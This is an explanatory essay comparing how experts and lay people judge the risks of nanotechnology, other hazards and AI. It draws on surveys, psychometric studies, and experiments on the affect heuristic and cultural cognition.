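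The differences by sex and discipline rest on small groups, since about 50 of the 363 scientists were women and about 36 were materials scientists. The result for materials scientists comes only from this sample, but other surveys also found differences between women and men. *Scientists’ Ethical Obligations and Social Responsibility for Nanotechnology Research* (Corley, Kim and Scheufele, 2015) analyses the same team's 2011 survey of American nanoscientists. When asked whether federal funding agencies should require laboratories to have guidelines that protect workers from unhealthy exposure to nanomaterials, women averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 and men averaged 3.99. Women and men did not differ significantly on the seven other statements about ethics and responsibility. Among the public, Australian women were more likely than men to see a risk in every use of nanotechnology, and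 American women moved further towards worry than men did after Hart's briefing.

The 2011 survey went to 1,405 scientists whose work others had cited at least 39 times in two years, compared with at least five times for the 2007 survey, and 444 replied. They still saw little danger overall. On average, they rated their agreement that nanotechnology is risky for society at 2.42 out of 5, and that it is useful for society at 4.77. Even so, almost all agreed that laboratory directors have an ethical obligation to protect their workers. When asked where regulation should take place, 55 percent chose the national level, 32 percent the international level and 10 percent the local or state level. The survey included no members of the public, so it cannot show whether the 2007 gaps between experts and the public had closed.

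### What people said when they had time to discuss

The American public's greater worry about jobs and privacy in 2007 might have been only people's first thoughts on the telephone. Longer discussions can partly test this. Harthorn, an anthropologist, worked with Nick Pidgeon and others on workshops in the United States and Britain where members of the public discussed nanotechnology for energy and for health, and the team published its findings in 2009.

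Harthorn reports that participants thought more about nanotechnology's benefits than its risks. Their views depended on the application and differed only subtly between the two countries. When they did discuss risk, they gave more weight to social questions than technical ones. Because they had time to learn and talk, this result makes it less likely that the public's interest in social risks is only a product of hurried interviews.

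Harthorn's list of the public's longer-range concerns includes social risks such as surveillance, distrust of industry, suspected collusion between companies and government, and fair access to new medicines, but not lost jobs. The workshops therefore support the general finding that the public cares about social risks, but the evidence that it worries more than scientists about employment still comes from the 2007 surveys. Workshops are also small and cannot yield percentages for a whole country.

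The German researchers combined their survey with 30 one-to-one interviews and two group discussions of ten people each. Hardly any participants could explain how nanotechnology worked, even when pressed, but they liked it. They thought of self-cleaning surfaces and ever smaller devices, hoped it would solve large problems, and tended to push uncomfortable feelings aside. Simons and colleagues conclude that approval rested on hope and fascination, and that worry was low because people had no vivid picture of harm. They warn that attitudes could change suddenly if the news linked nanotechnology to actual injuries.

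The best-supported finding about the public is that people view nanotechnology favorably but know little about it. Harthorn cites an analysis of 22 surveys conducted in North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009, which found that people focused on the benefits but were very uncertain. According to Besley, about half of the respondents in those surveys were not familiar with nanotechnology at all. Because these opinions are so loosely held, a difference of a few points between the public and scientists in any one year may not last.

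Experts may also misjudge what the public objects to. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* describes a study in which experts named direct physical contact with a product as crucial to whether society would accept it. That would explain some resistance to nanotechnology in food, but it leaves out the distrust and questions of fairness on Harthorn's list. *Ethics, Risk and Benefits Associated with Different Applications of Nanotechnology* also suggests that experts may have underestimated the public's moral and ethical concerns.

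### Position and the losses people notice

Groups may differ because a person's position shapes which losses they notice. A chemist who develops a new fibre sees how strong it is, a toxicologist sees what it does to cells, and a factory worker sees which machine it might make obsolete. None of them need be careless or badly informed. If this is right, experts with different jobs should disagree with one another, not only with the public.

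*Scientists versus Regulators* reports that nanoscientists and engineers saw significantly less risk in nanotechnology than both regulators and researchers who study its health and environmental effects. Harthorn describes what appears to be the same online survey, of 424 experts. M. C. Powell's interview research, published in 2007, also found that scientists' views of the risks can depend on their discipline and the kind of research they do. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness* mentions other work that suggests an optimism bias among people who develop nanomaterials, compared with people who study or manage the materials' risks.

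The 363 scientists surveyed in 2007 were mostly chemists, physicists and engineers, the experts who saw the least risk in that comparison. A survey of toxicologists would presumably have found an even larger gap between experts and the American public, with the experts more worried about health risks. It might also have found experts more worried than the public in Switzerland or Australia, though we can't tell from these data.

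People's jobs can affect their views through what they see at work or through what they stand to lose. In the 2011 survey, university scientists were less keen than others on compulsory safety guidelines for federally funded laboratories (an average of 3.95 compared with 4.53), possibly because many of them ran or worked in the laboratories that would have to follow the guidelines. The company leaders whom Harthorn describes may show both effects, since they saw high risks in materials they knew well and opposed rules that would cost them money.

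The idea that people's jobs shape their risk ratings has two problems. Regulators and researchers on health effects have quite different jobs, yet their ratings did not differ significantly. Cause could also run the other way, because someone who already worries about chemicals may be more likely to become a toxicologist. The explanation based on lost jobs is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Testing it would require comparing people whose work nanotechnology might replace with people whose jobs are secure.

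### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, offered a different account, based on how far people are from the work that produces knowledge. People who produce the knowledge know its weak points and are fairly uncertain about it. People one step removed, who rely on the results and are committed to the technology, are the most confident. People further away, who distrust the institutions involved, are also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a plot of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

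How the idea applies depends on which knowledge is in question. Nanoscientists are close to the knowledge of how to make their materials, but at least one step removed from the knowledge of how safe those materials are. Toxicologists should therefore be uncertain about safety, and nanoscientists confident. The lower risk ratings of nanoscientists and engineers fit this if perceived risk is a fair substitute for uncertainty. It may not be, since a toxicologist can be quite certain that a particle is dangerous.

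Regulators fit MacKenzie's trough on one question but not on another. They use safety research more than they produce it, so the theory predicts that they should be confident, but they saw about as much risk as the researchers did. On regulation itself, they are the insiders, and Harthorn reports that they had less confidence than other experts in the capacity to regulate, as MacKenzie's account predicts. Because the theory lets the analyst choose who is "closest" on each question, it is difficult to refute.

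The public resembles MacKenzie's distant group only in some countries. Swiss lay people trusted government agencies less than the experts did and saw more risk, as that group does. Americans in 2007 were distant from nanotechnology in the sense that most had heard little about it, but they trusted scientists and were less likely than the scientists to expect new health problems. They were closer to having no opinion than to being estranged. Labour economists would be the people closest to the relevant knowledge about lost jobs, but none of these studies surveyed them as a group.

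## How experts and the public rate hazards on the same scales

The Swiss researchers who compared lay people's and experts' views of nanotechnology used the psychometric approach, a method from psychologists who began comparing hazards in the 1970s. People score many hazards on the same numerical scales, and researchers use statistics to find which features drive perceived risk. Rating a lawnmower, a pesticide and a reactor on the same scales helps to show whether experts and the public disagree about technology in general or only about certain kinds of danger. *Perception of risk* (1987), a review in *Science*, states that the practical aim is to help officials anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail.

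### From scores to dread

For *Rating the Risks*, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein first chose 30 activities and technologies for participants to rate, including football, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. They told participants to think of the ways each could kill people. For motor vehicles, for instance, participants were to include deaths in collisions with bicycles and pedestrians.

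Participants then ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant that an item was 20 times as risky as the lowest-ranked one. They also rated every item on nine features that might explain these scores, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, whether it is likely to kill many people at once and how much people dread it.

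Ratings of many of the nine features were correlated. For example, participants usually thought that people understood and could control the risks they took voluntarily. The psychologists used factor analysis, the method that Besley's team later applied to nanoscientists, and found that two factors could summarize all nine features. In later studies with more hazards, psychologists named the two factors dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers risks that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Unfamiliarity covers risks that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

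Finally, the psychologists tested how well the features predicted the risk scores. For the members of the League of Women Voters and the students, they combined four measures: the deaths people expected in a normal year, how much worse they thought a disastrous year would be, and their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The combination had a correlation of 0.95 with perceived risk, where 1 would be a perfect fit. It therefore accounts for about 90 percent (0.95 squared) of the variation in perceived risk between hazards.

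Nuclear power and medical X-rays both expose people to radiation, but participants rated them very differently. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on every feature. Participants saw X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd for risk, far below nuclear power, so a general fear of radiation would not explain their answers.

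### Four groups and thirty hazards

The lay participants were 40 League members, 30 college students and 25 business and professional people from a local Active Club. The 15 experts were people from around the United States whose work involved assessing risks, including a geographer, a lawyer, an economist and a biochemist.

| Group | Number of people | Rank of nuclear power | Correlation of risk scores with annual deaths |
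|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1st | 0.62 |
| Students | 30 | 1st | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 8th | 0.56 |
| Experts | 15 | 20th | 0.92 |

For the last column, the psychologists looked for the best technical estimate of how many people each item killed in a year, and found one for 25 of the 30 items. Some estimates, such as the one for handguns, came from counts of known victims, while others, such as the one for power stations, were uncertain calculations. Differences in annual deaths account for about 85 percent of the variation in the experts' scores, but only 25 to 38 percent of the variation in the lay groups' scores.

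The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest item on the list, even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than any other. They were thinking about what could happen in a bad year and about the other features that made nuclear power frightening. Ignorance of the death rates alone therefore doesn't explain why they disagreed with the experts.

All four groups, including the experts, gave similar average ratings on the nine features, so the experts agreed with the others that nuclear power was unfamiliar, hard to control and dreaded. However, the experts' ratings of how risky the hazards were had no relation to any of the nine features. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the experts took risk to mean annual deaths.

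However, the experts rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power as riskier than the lay groups did, and ranked X-rays seventh. More than 30 years later, Slovic (2012) described the same pattern in *The perception gap*. Most radiation experts see less risk than the public in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and radon. Like the 2007 nanotechnology surveys, these results contradict the rule that experts worry less than the public.

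The claim that experts simply follow death rates has much weaker support than the ranks themselves. It rests on 15 people, none of whom could have been a specialist in more than a few of the 30 hazards. They had also just heard instructions to think about deaths. A risk analyst who remembers the mortality statistics will probably use them here, even if he would describe risk more broadly in conversation. The lay participants heard the same instructions and still departed from the death rates, so the contrast between the groups is informative, though the instructions left out lost jobs and other social risks.

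Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, disputed the claim using his own data. *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reviews his 2002 study of nuclear waste, which found that experts rated the risk differently from the public, but that much the same factors explained both groups' ratings. If that is right, a nuclear engineer's view of waste depends on his attitudes and feelings, just as a layperson's does, and he is less worried because his attitudes are different.

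Both findings may be correct. Motor vehicles and handguns kill a known number of people each year, and an expert who scores 30 hazards in one sitting can rely on those numbers. Nuclear waste has no comparable record of deaths, so an expert has to judge it in some other way. Nanotechnology had no known death rate in 2007 either, so its experts could not have based their ratings on one.

### Toxicologists, doctors and the Canadian public

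In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic published a survey comparing members of the American Society of Toxicology with members of the public. They avoided one weakness of the 30-hazard study by asking specialists about their own subject. Both groups answered questions about basic ideas in toxicology and about how risky chemicals were, and their answers differed widely.

Part of the disagreement in such surveys is about dose. If a town's water contains a trace of a chemical that causes cancer in rats, a toxicologist will want to know how much, because a small enough amount of most poisons does no harm. Someone who thinks of water as either clean or contaminated will consider it contaminated whatever the amount. Here the public may simply lack knowledge about doses, and explaining them could change some minds, as the deficit model would predict.

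The rest of the results fit that model less well. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict what a chemical will do to people, which is one of the main questions of their profession. Many of them would have agreed with a member of the public who distrusted a reassuring estimate based on rats. Toxicologists who worked in industry also saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

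A Canadian survey in 1993 repeated the exercise and again found that the public saw more risk than toxicologists in most hazards. Among the public, 60.9 percent also agreed that a risk-free environment was an attainable goal, compared with 20 percent of the toxicologists. People who believe that a society can remove all risk have reason to see a small remaining risk as someone's failure.

Krewski and colleagues updated these figures in 2004. They defined experts by profession and recruited them through two associations' newsletters. Seventy-five physicians and 50 toxicologists scored 30 health hazards from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk), and the team compared their scores with those from a survey of the Canadian public from the same year. The public's average score was 3.02 and the experts' was 2.68.

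Experts and the public put the hazards in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Both placed smoking first and obesity second. The public was much more likely than the experts to rate waiting lists for health care, pesticides and breast implants as high risks. The experts gave higher scores than the public to smoking, obesity, physical inactivity, natural health products and poverty.

Experts' and the public's average scores for unemployment did not differ significantly. By the share of people who called it a high risk, it ranked 11th of the 30 hazards among experts and 16th among the public. The question was about the risk to health, not the likelihood of job losses. Still, the result shows that experts can take a social harm as seriously as the public when it falls within their own field. Doctors meet patients who have lost their jobs, and medical research has long linked poverty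 to illness, whereas nanoscientists don't encounter such evidence about employment in their work.

Physicians and toxicologists also differed from each other. Physicians saw more risk than toxicologists in pesticides (2.58 against 2.14) and genetically modified food (1.79 against 1.41). Toxicologists saw more risk in X-rays (1.95 against 1.66), blood transfusions and vaccines. Each profession apparently saw less risk in the hazards it handles itself. Familiarity, better knowledge or a wish to think well of one's own work could produce this pattern, but none of these explains why toxicologists also saw more risk in stress and genetic make-up.

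The physicians' figures need caution because only 5 percent responded, with 75 replies to an invitation sent out with 1,500 newsletters of the Canadian Medical Association. The toxicologists returned 50 replies to about 128 newsletters, or 39 percent. Doctors who return a form about health risks might well take those risks more seriously than other doctors do. If so, the survey understates the gap between the medical profession and the public.

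### Whether expertise is the cause

A difference between expert and public ratings can come from the makeup of the two groups rather than from expertise. Suppose that men give hazards an average risk score of 40 and women give them 60, whatever their jobs. A panel of experts that is 80 percent male will average 44, and a public that is half male will average 50. This six-point gap is due entirely to the different share of men in each group.

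In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) examined the nine empirical studies that then existed and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public. The early studies had weak methods. In the more recent ones, the experts and the public also differed in social and demographic characteristics that other research had linked to perceived risk. Rowe and Wright found just as little support for the belief that experts judge risk more accurately. Later studies of insurance underwriters and pilots tested this more directly.

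They concluded that the nine studies reported gaps between experts and other people, but that the evidence was not good enough to show what caused them. It is also not obvious what a fair comparison would be. Researchers can easily find a lay group that matches a group of toxicologists in age and sex, but matching education is harder because toxicologists need so much of it. One solution would be to compare toxicologists with, for example, historians who hold doctorates, but few researchers have done that.

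The objection is reasonable because sex and social position seem to affect how people rate hazards. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported on a survey of about 1,500 Americans in which white men rated most hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Most of the difference came from about 30 percent of the white men, who gave very low ratings, while the rest answered much like everyone else. This 30 percent had more education and higher incomes than the other respondents, held more conservative views and trusted institutions more.

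Senior scientists and engineers at that time were mostly white men with good incomes, so a panel of experts would have included many of them. Men in this group may have seen less danger in technology because they ran much of it, profited from it and seldom lived near its waste. A woman living beside a chemical works has none of these advantages, even if she is well educated. But the survey can't establish that social position causes the low risk ratings, since an optimistic view of technology might also lead people into well-paid technical careers.

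The Canadian surveys differ on whether male and female experts rate risks differently. In 1993 female toxicologists tended to see more risk than male ones, particularly from asbestos, breast implants, chemical pollution and nuclear waste. These men and women had similar training, so expertise had evidently not removed the difference. In 2004 the difference was gone. The female experts' ratings averaged 2.71 and the male experts' 2.67. If half of that year's experts had been women, rather than a third, the experts' overall average would have risen only from 2.68 to 2.69. Sex therefore can't explain why the experts rated the hazards a third of a point lower than the public did, although age, income and education still might.

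Other studies give some idea of where real gaps are likely. Krewski and colleagues cite a study of the North Sea oil and gas industry that found no notable differences in how experts and non-experts perceived the occurrence of hazardous events. The study's researchers suggested that the two groups may differ mainly over extreme hazards. In a study of radiation and nuclear testing in Kazakhstan, villagers were the most averse to the risk, followed by physicians and then research scientists. But the villagers and scientists differed in far more than their knowledge of radiation, which is the difficulty Rowe and Wright described.

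### Seventy-one scenarios about AI

Psychologists and communication researchers now apply the method to artificial intelligence. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academics who work on AI about 71 short scenarios for the next ten years (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, preprint, August 2025). The scenarios ranged from AI that helps people with their tasks to the end of humanity.

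Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall if it came true. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100 percent, so an average risk of 0 means the middle of the scale, not the absence of risk. They left a further question about harm to society out of the analysis because the answers closely followed those on personal risk.

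| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

The experts expected more of the scenarios to happen than the public did, saw less risk in them and thought them more useful. Even so, they were slightly negative about the scenarios overall. Brauner and colleagues warn that such averages depend on which scenarios are included, and everyone's score would have been higher if the list had contained fewer catastrophes. The difference between the groups is more meaningful, and the researchers describe it as statistically significant but generally small.

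The averages also hide much disagreement about particular scenarios. By a count of the published scores, the experts saw more risk than the public in 17 of the 71.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flies aeroplanes by itself | 44.9% | 25.2% | −13.0% | 37.0% |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4% | 29.7% | 12.8% | 45.9% |
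| destroys many jobs | 56.5% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| destroys humanity | −76.0% | −19.8% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| writes news independently | 81.0% | 55.5% | 70.2% | 50.3% |
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7% | 13.0% | 62.3% | 38.2% |

The public was far more worried than the experts about machines in charge of aeroplanes and medical treatment, where a failure could kill and the passenger or patient has little control. This looks like dread, though the researchers did not ask about features such as control. The risks that worried the experts more were mostly biased, intrusive or misused systems. They rated the risk of misuse by criminals at 77.8 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for the public.

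These figures are imprecise because each respondent rated only 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public. If answers to one scenario vary as much as the published answers do overall, a gap of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance. The gaps on aeroplanes and medical treatment are much larger than that. The experts' greater worry about biased systems is borderline, and their greater worry about automated news could be due to chance in who rated that scenario.

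The two groups gave job losses almost the same risk score, and the experts thought such losses somewhat more likely than the public did. But they disagreed about whether job losses would be bad, which the risk scores alone don't show. The experts' overall value for "destroys many jobs" was 2.9 percent, close to neutral, while the public's was −33.5 percent. The experts may have had in mind an economy that needs less drudgery, or they may have felt secure in their own jobs. They rated the risk of AI threatening their own professional future at −13.3 percent, compared with 15.1 percent among the public.

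The scenario about the end of humanity also shows how loosely people use the word "risk". If it came true, the danger to each respondent could hardly be greater, yet the experts' average was only 30.7 percent, lower than for lost jobs. Many experts presumably gave a low score because they thought it would not happen, while others may have scored how bad it would be if it did, so the same score can reflect two quite different opinions.

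### Different ratings or different weights

Two people can disagree about the overall value of AI because they see different risks and benefits, or because they see the same ones and care about them differently. Brauner and colleagues used regression, which finds the equation that best predicts one answer from others. Written in percentage points, their equations are:

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

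experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The numbers before risk and benefit are their weights. If two people rate the benefit the same but one rates the risk 10 points higher, that person's value for AI is 3.6 points lower in the public's equation and 2 points lower in the experts' equation. Brauner and colleagues stress this difference and conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does.

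The equations also make it possible to separate the weights from the ratings. The following is arithmetic on the published figures, not a result that the team reports. Put the experts' average ratings into the public's equation:

−3.6 − (0.361 × 19.3) + (0.703 × 15.3) = 0.2

Then put the public's average ratings into the experts' equation:

−10.1 − (0.195 × 34.7) + (0.623 × −5.2) = −20.1

| Predicted overall value | Public's equation | Experts' equation |
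|---|---|---|
| Public's ratings | −19.8% | −20.1% |
| Experts' ratings | 0.2% | −4.3% |

Switching equations changes the result by less than 5 points, while switching ratings changes it by 16 to 20. The average gap therefore comes almost entirely from the different ratings. The experts' smaller weight on risk changes the result by about 6 points when applied to the public's ratings, but their equation also starts 6.5 points lower, and the two effects cancel out.

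The public's lower valuation of these scenarios is associated more with doubt about whether they would be useful than with perceived risk. In the public's equation, the experts' lower risk ratings add 5.6 points to the overall value, and their higher benefit ratings add 14.4. On these figures, a campaign that persuaded people only that AI was safer would close a little over a third of the 15.7-point gap.

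That last step assumes that ratings of risk and benefit produce the overall judgment. The overall judgment may instead come first, because people often adjust both ratings to match how much they like or dislike something, a habit known as the affect heuristic. The regressions can't show which order is correct.

Brauner and colleagues also averaged people's answers for each scenario and fitted the equations to those averages. The weights on risk were nearly the same, 0.483 for the experts and 0.504 for the public. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives 2.5 percent, and putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation gives −27.9 percent. In this analysis, the experts would be more negative than the public if they saw the same risks and benefits, so the ratings again account for the gap.

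The equations based on averages fit much better because averaging smooths out individual differences. For the experts, the averaged equation explained 92 percent of the variation, compared with 55 percent for the equation across individuals. The correlation of 0.95 in the original 30-hazard work also came from averages, so it is better evidence about why the public fears one hazard more than another than about why one person is more fearful than another.

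*Rating the Risks* found that experts and lay people described hazards alike but differed in how they turned those descriptions into risk scores. The result for AI is nearly the opposite, since the two groups differ in the descriptions themselves. The comparison is loose, because dread and familiarity are different kinds of measures from risk and benefit. Still, it suggests that disagreement about AI may depend more on what people expect it to do, and those expectations are at least open to evidence.

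The result may not hold for AI experts in general. The team wrote to about 450 people, starting with its own contacts and researchers who had recently published papers, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. This is a convenience sample, which has no margin of error in the usual sense because the population it represents is unknown. The study counted people as experts if they had at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field. Most of the 119 who qualified lived in Germany. Eleven claimed only basic knowledge and 51 called themselves well informed, so fewer than half considered themselves experts.

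Rowe and Wright's objection applies to this sample as well. About 78 percent of the experts were men, compared with 48 percent of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51. The published comparison of averages does not adjust for either difference. Sex alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap in risk ratings, because men's and women's ratings would have to differ by about 50 points, a quarter of the scale. Youth, education and a career that depends on AI could each explain more of the gap, and a survey of young German academics in other subjects would help to separate their effects from the effect of knowledge of AI.

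## Experiments on feelings, values and information

The survey about AI could not show whether seeing risks in a technology makes people dislike it or the reverse, because surveys record only which answers go together. In an experiment, the researchers decide who reads what, usually at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the reading or chance. Psychologists and political scientists have run such experiments on nuclear power, food preservatives and nanotechnology. Their participants were students, consumers and ordinary adults, so any conclusions about experts are inferences.

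### One feeling behind two ratings

The actual risks and benefits of technologies probably rise together a little, because a useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but one that is useless and dangerous is likely to be banned. In people's ratings, however, higher benefit goes with lower risk. People tend to see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and smoking, alcohol and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial.

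Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that this pattern depended on how much a person liked the thing in question. For example, a man who dislikes pesticides tells a survey that they are very dangerous and not very useful because he bases both answers on his dislike, though he has never compared a harvest with pesticides to one without. Judging risks and benefits by feeling in this way is called the affect heuristic.

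The 1994 data could also be explained without feelings. A careful person might weigh the benefit against the risk and report the balance on both scales, which would produce the same pattern. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) described two studies meant to distinguish these explanations in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Of these students, 28 had about five seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had no time limit. Time pressure leaves less time to deliberate, so it should strengthen the link between risk and benefit ratings only if that link comes from something quicker, such as a feeling. Averaged over the items, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic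 drinks it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without. But when the researchers calculated the correlation within each student's own list, the averages were closer, at −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference only approached statistical significance. With so few students, this is weak evidence. If time pressure does have this effect, it is relevant to the 2007 nanotechnology surveys, because the public answered by telephone and may have relied more on feeling than the scientists, who filled in printed forms.

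The second study used a little over 200 students at the University of Oregon. They rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and then rated them again. Each student read only one kind of paragraph, which presented the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high or the benefit as low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, said that it supplies a substantial share of American electricity, reduces dependence on imported oil and can meet growing demand, while the low-benefit text put the share at only a small percentage. The high-benefit text did not mention safety, so a reader who judged risk and benefit separately would have had no reason to change their rating of the risk.

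Many students changed both ratings. After the low-risk text on nuclear power, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text made no claim about benefits. But across all 657 cases, the texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 percent, and did not change in the rest.

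### A larger replication

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the Oregon study with the same texts and 1,552 online participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

| What the text claimed | Rating the text left out | Predicted change | Average change |
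|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The prediction failed for the last text, because people who read that a technology was of little use did not come to see it as more dangerous. In the original study, the only two of the 12 texts that did not fit the prediction were also low-benefit ones, on nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that uselessness may not arouse much feeling, or that people sense that useless things are seldom very risky.

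People who read that the benefit was high lowered their risk ratings by 0.48 points more than people who read that it was low, so information about benefit alone changes perceived risk. As in Hart's poll, some people may have changed an answer only because they were asked again, but both groups answered twice, so this should not explain the difference between them.

It is less certain that feelings cause the effect. Efendić and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original showed this, and that people may just read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". They also cite one study that did not find the usual pattern, in which judgments of risk and benefit move in opposite directions. Memory might also explain the effect. According to a summary on Newswise, an experiment by Emir Efendić with 143 people found that risk judgments depended more on how readily people could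 recall occurrences of a danger than on their feelings about it, although recalling occurrences also changed the feelings. People might also reasonably infer that an industry with a good safety record may be well run, and therefore more likely to deliver what it promises.

Whatever the cause, the effect is large enough to matter for the gap between experts and the public. The high-benefit text moved perceived risk by about 7 percent of the scale. In the German survey by Brauner's team, AI academics and the public differed in perceived risk by about 8 percent of its scale. The public also saw less benefit than the academics did, as one would expect if the public simply liked AI less. People who choose to work on AI presumably do feel warmer towards it. The experimental result also casts doubt on any attempt to separate the effects of risk and benefit in that survey, because convincing people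 that AI was useful would probably lower their risk ratings too.

The affect heuristic only partly explains the answers of the American nanoscientists in the 2007 survey. They were more hopeful than the public and less worried about most risks, as you would expect if they felt good about their field. But good feelings alone can't explain why they were more likely than the public to expect both a cleaner environment and more pollution. The lack of safety research presumably influenced their views on the environment more than their feelings did.

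### Product choices and frames

Readers of those paragraphs had to guess what the text left out. Steven Currall, a management researcher, and his colleagues instead told consumers about both the benefits and the risks. They first surveyed 503 Americans by telephone. According to a press release from Nature Nanotechnology (2006), respondents saw nanotechnology as less risky and more beneficial than pesticides or human genetic engineering, but as more risky and less beneficial than solar power or vaccinations.

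Currall's team then asked 4,542 likely consumers online about four invented products with various benefits and risks: a drug, a skin-care product, a car tyre and a coolant. Physics World's *A public risk* gives the example of a coolant that works 65 percent better than the nearest conventional one but is 12 percent worse for the atmosphere. The benefits influenced people's decisions more than the risks did, which surprised Currall. Benefits also increased people's likelihood of using a product by more when the risks were lower.

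That last result means that the weight people gave to a benefit depended on the risk, so they were not simply adding separate scores for the two. Suppose a better grip raises the share of drivers who would buy a tyre from 40 to 70 percent if the tyre is harmless, but only from 20 to 30 percent if it sheds toxic dust. The gain is 30 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second, whereas adding separate scores would give the same gain in both. The equations that Brauner's team fitted to opinions about AI do add separate scores, so they may give a benefit the wrong weight when people think a use of AI is dangerous.

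Currall's results describe how consumers choose but don't compare consumers with scientists. They also provide little information about social risks such as lost jobs, because a driver choosing a tyre gets the better grip himself and isn't prompted to think about tyre factory workers.

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to put first, and it can change people's judgments even without new facts. *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) reported an experiment built into a national survey of Americans. The frames affected people's emotions and opinions consistently, but the changes in opinion were not especially large. Frames about specific risks and benefits had more influence than frames based on general beliefs about the merits of science. An official who wanted to win people over would apparently do better to name a disease that nanotechnology might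 treat than to praise scientific progress.

Framing is a weak explanation for the 2007 gap, because both groups answered the same questions. It could have contributed only if vivid wording, such as the mention of surveillance devices, swayed the public more than the experts. Hart's briefing had a similarly uneven effect, mainly swaying people who knew little about nanotechnology.

### Values and two paragraphs about nanotechnology

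People also differ in what they want society to be like. Cultural cognition is the tendency to fit beliefs about risk to the values of one's social group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues argue that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than that it is dangerous. Without necessarily realising it, someone who values free markets may resist the idea that a new material is toxic because it would justify restrictions on business, while someone who blames business for inequality may readily accept the same idea.

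Kahan's team tested this on nanotechnology and published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a working paper by Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), gives the fullest account. In December 2006, 1,862 American adults from an online panel answered 30 questions that placed them on two scales. One ran from individualist to communitarian, and the other from hierarchical (respectful of rank and authority) to egalitarian.

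All the participants read a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 1,500 then said whether its risks or its benefits would be greater, and whether slightly or greatly. The other 350 or so read two more paragraphs before answering the same question. One described benefits such as stronger materials, new treatments and cheaper energy. The other said that research on the risks was inconclusive but that some materials might be harmful to breathe in, damage the environment, or be used for invisible monitoring devices. It did not mention jobs. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more favourable views.

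| Values | Definition only | With the two paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The average hardly differed between people who read the paragraphs and people who did not, but the readers were more divided. Hierarchical individualists who read them were more favourable to nanotechnology than those who did not, while egalitarian communitarians who read them were less favourable. Individualism seems to have mattered more than hierarchy, because both kinds of communitarian were more worried, by the same amount, if they had read the paragraphs. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a related paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues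 on the same research, connects this to the affect heuristic. People's views of nanotechnology came largely from feeling, and their values determined how the information changed those views.

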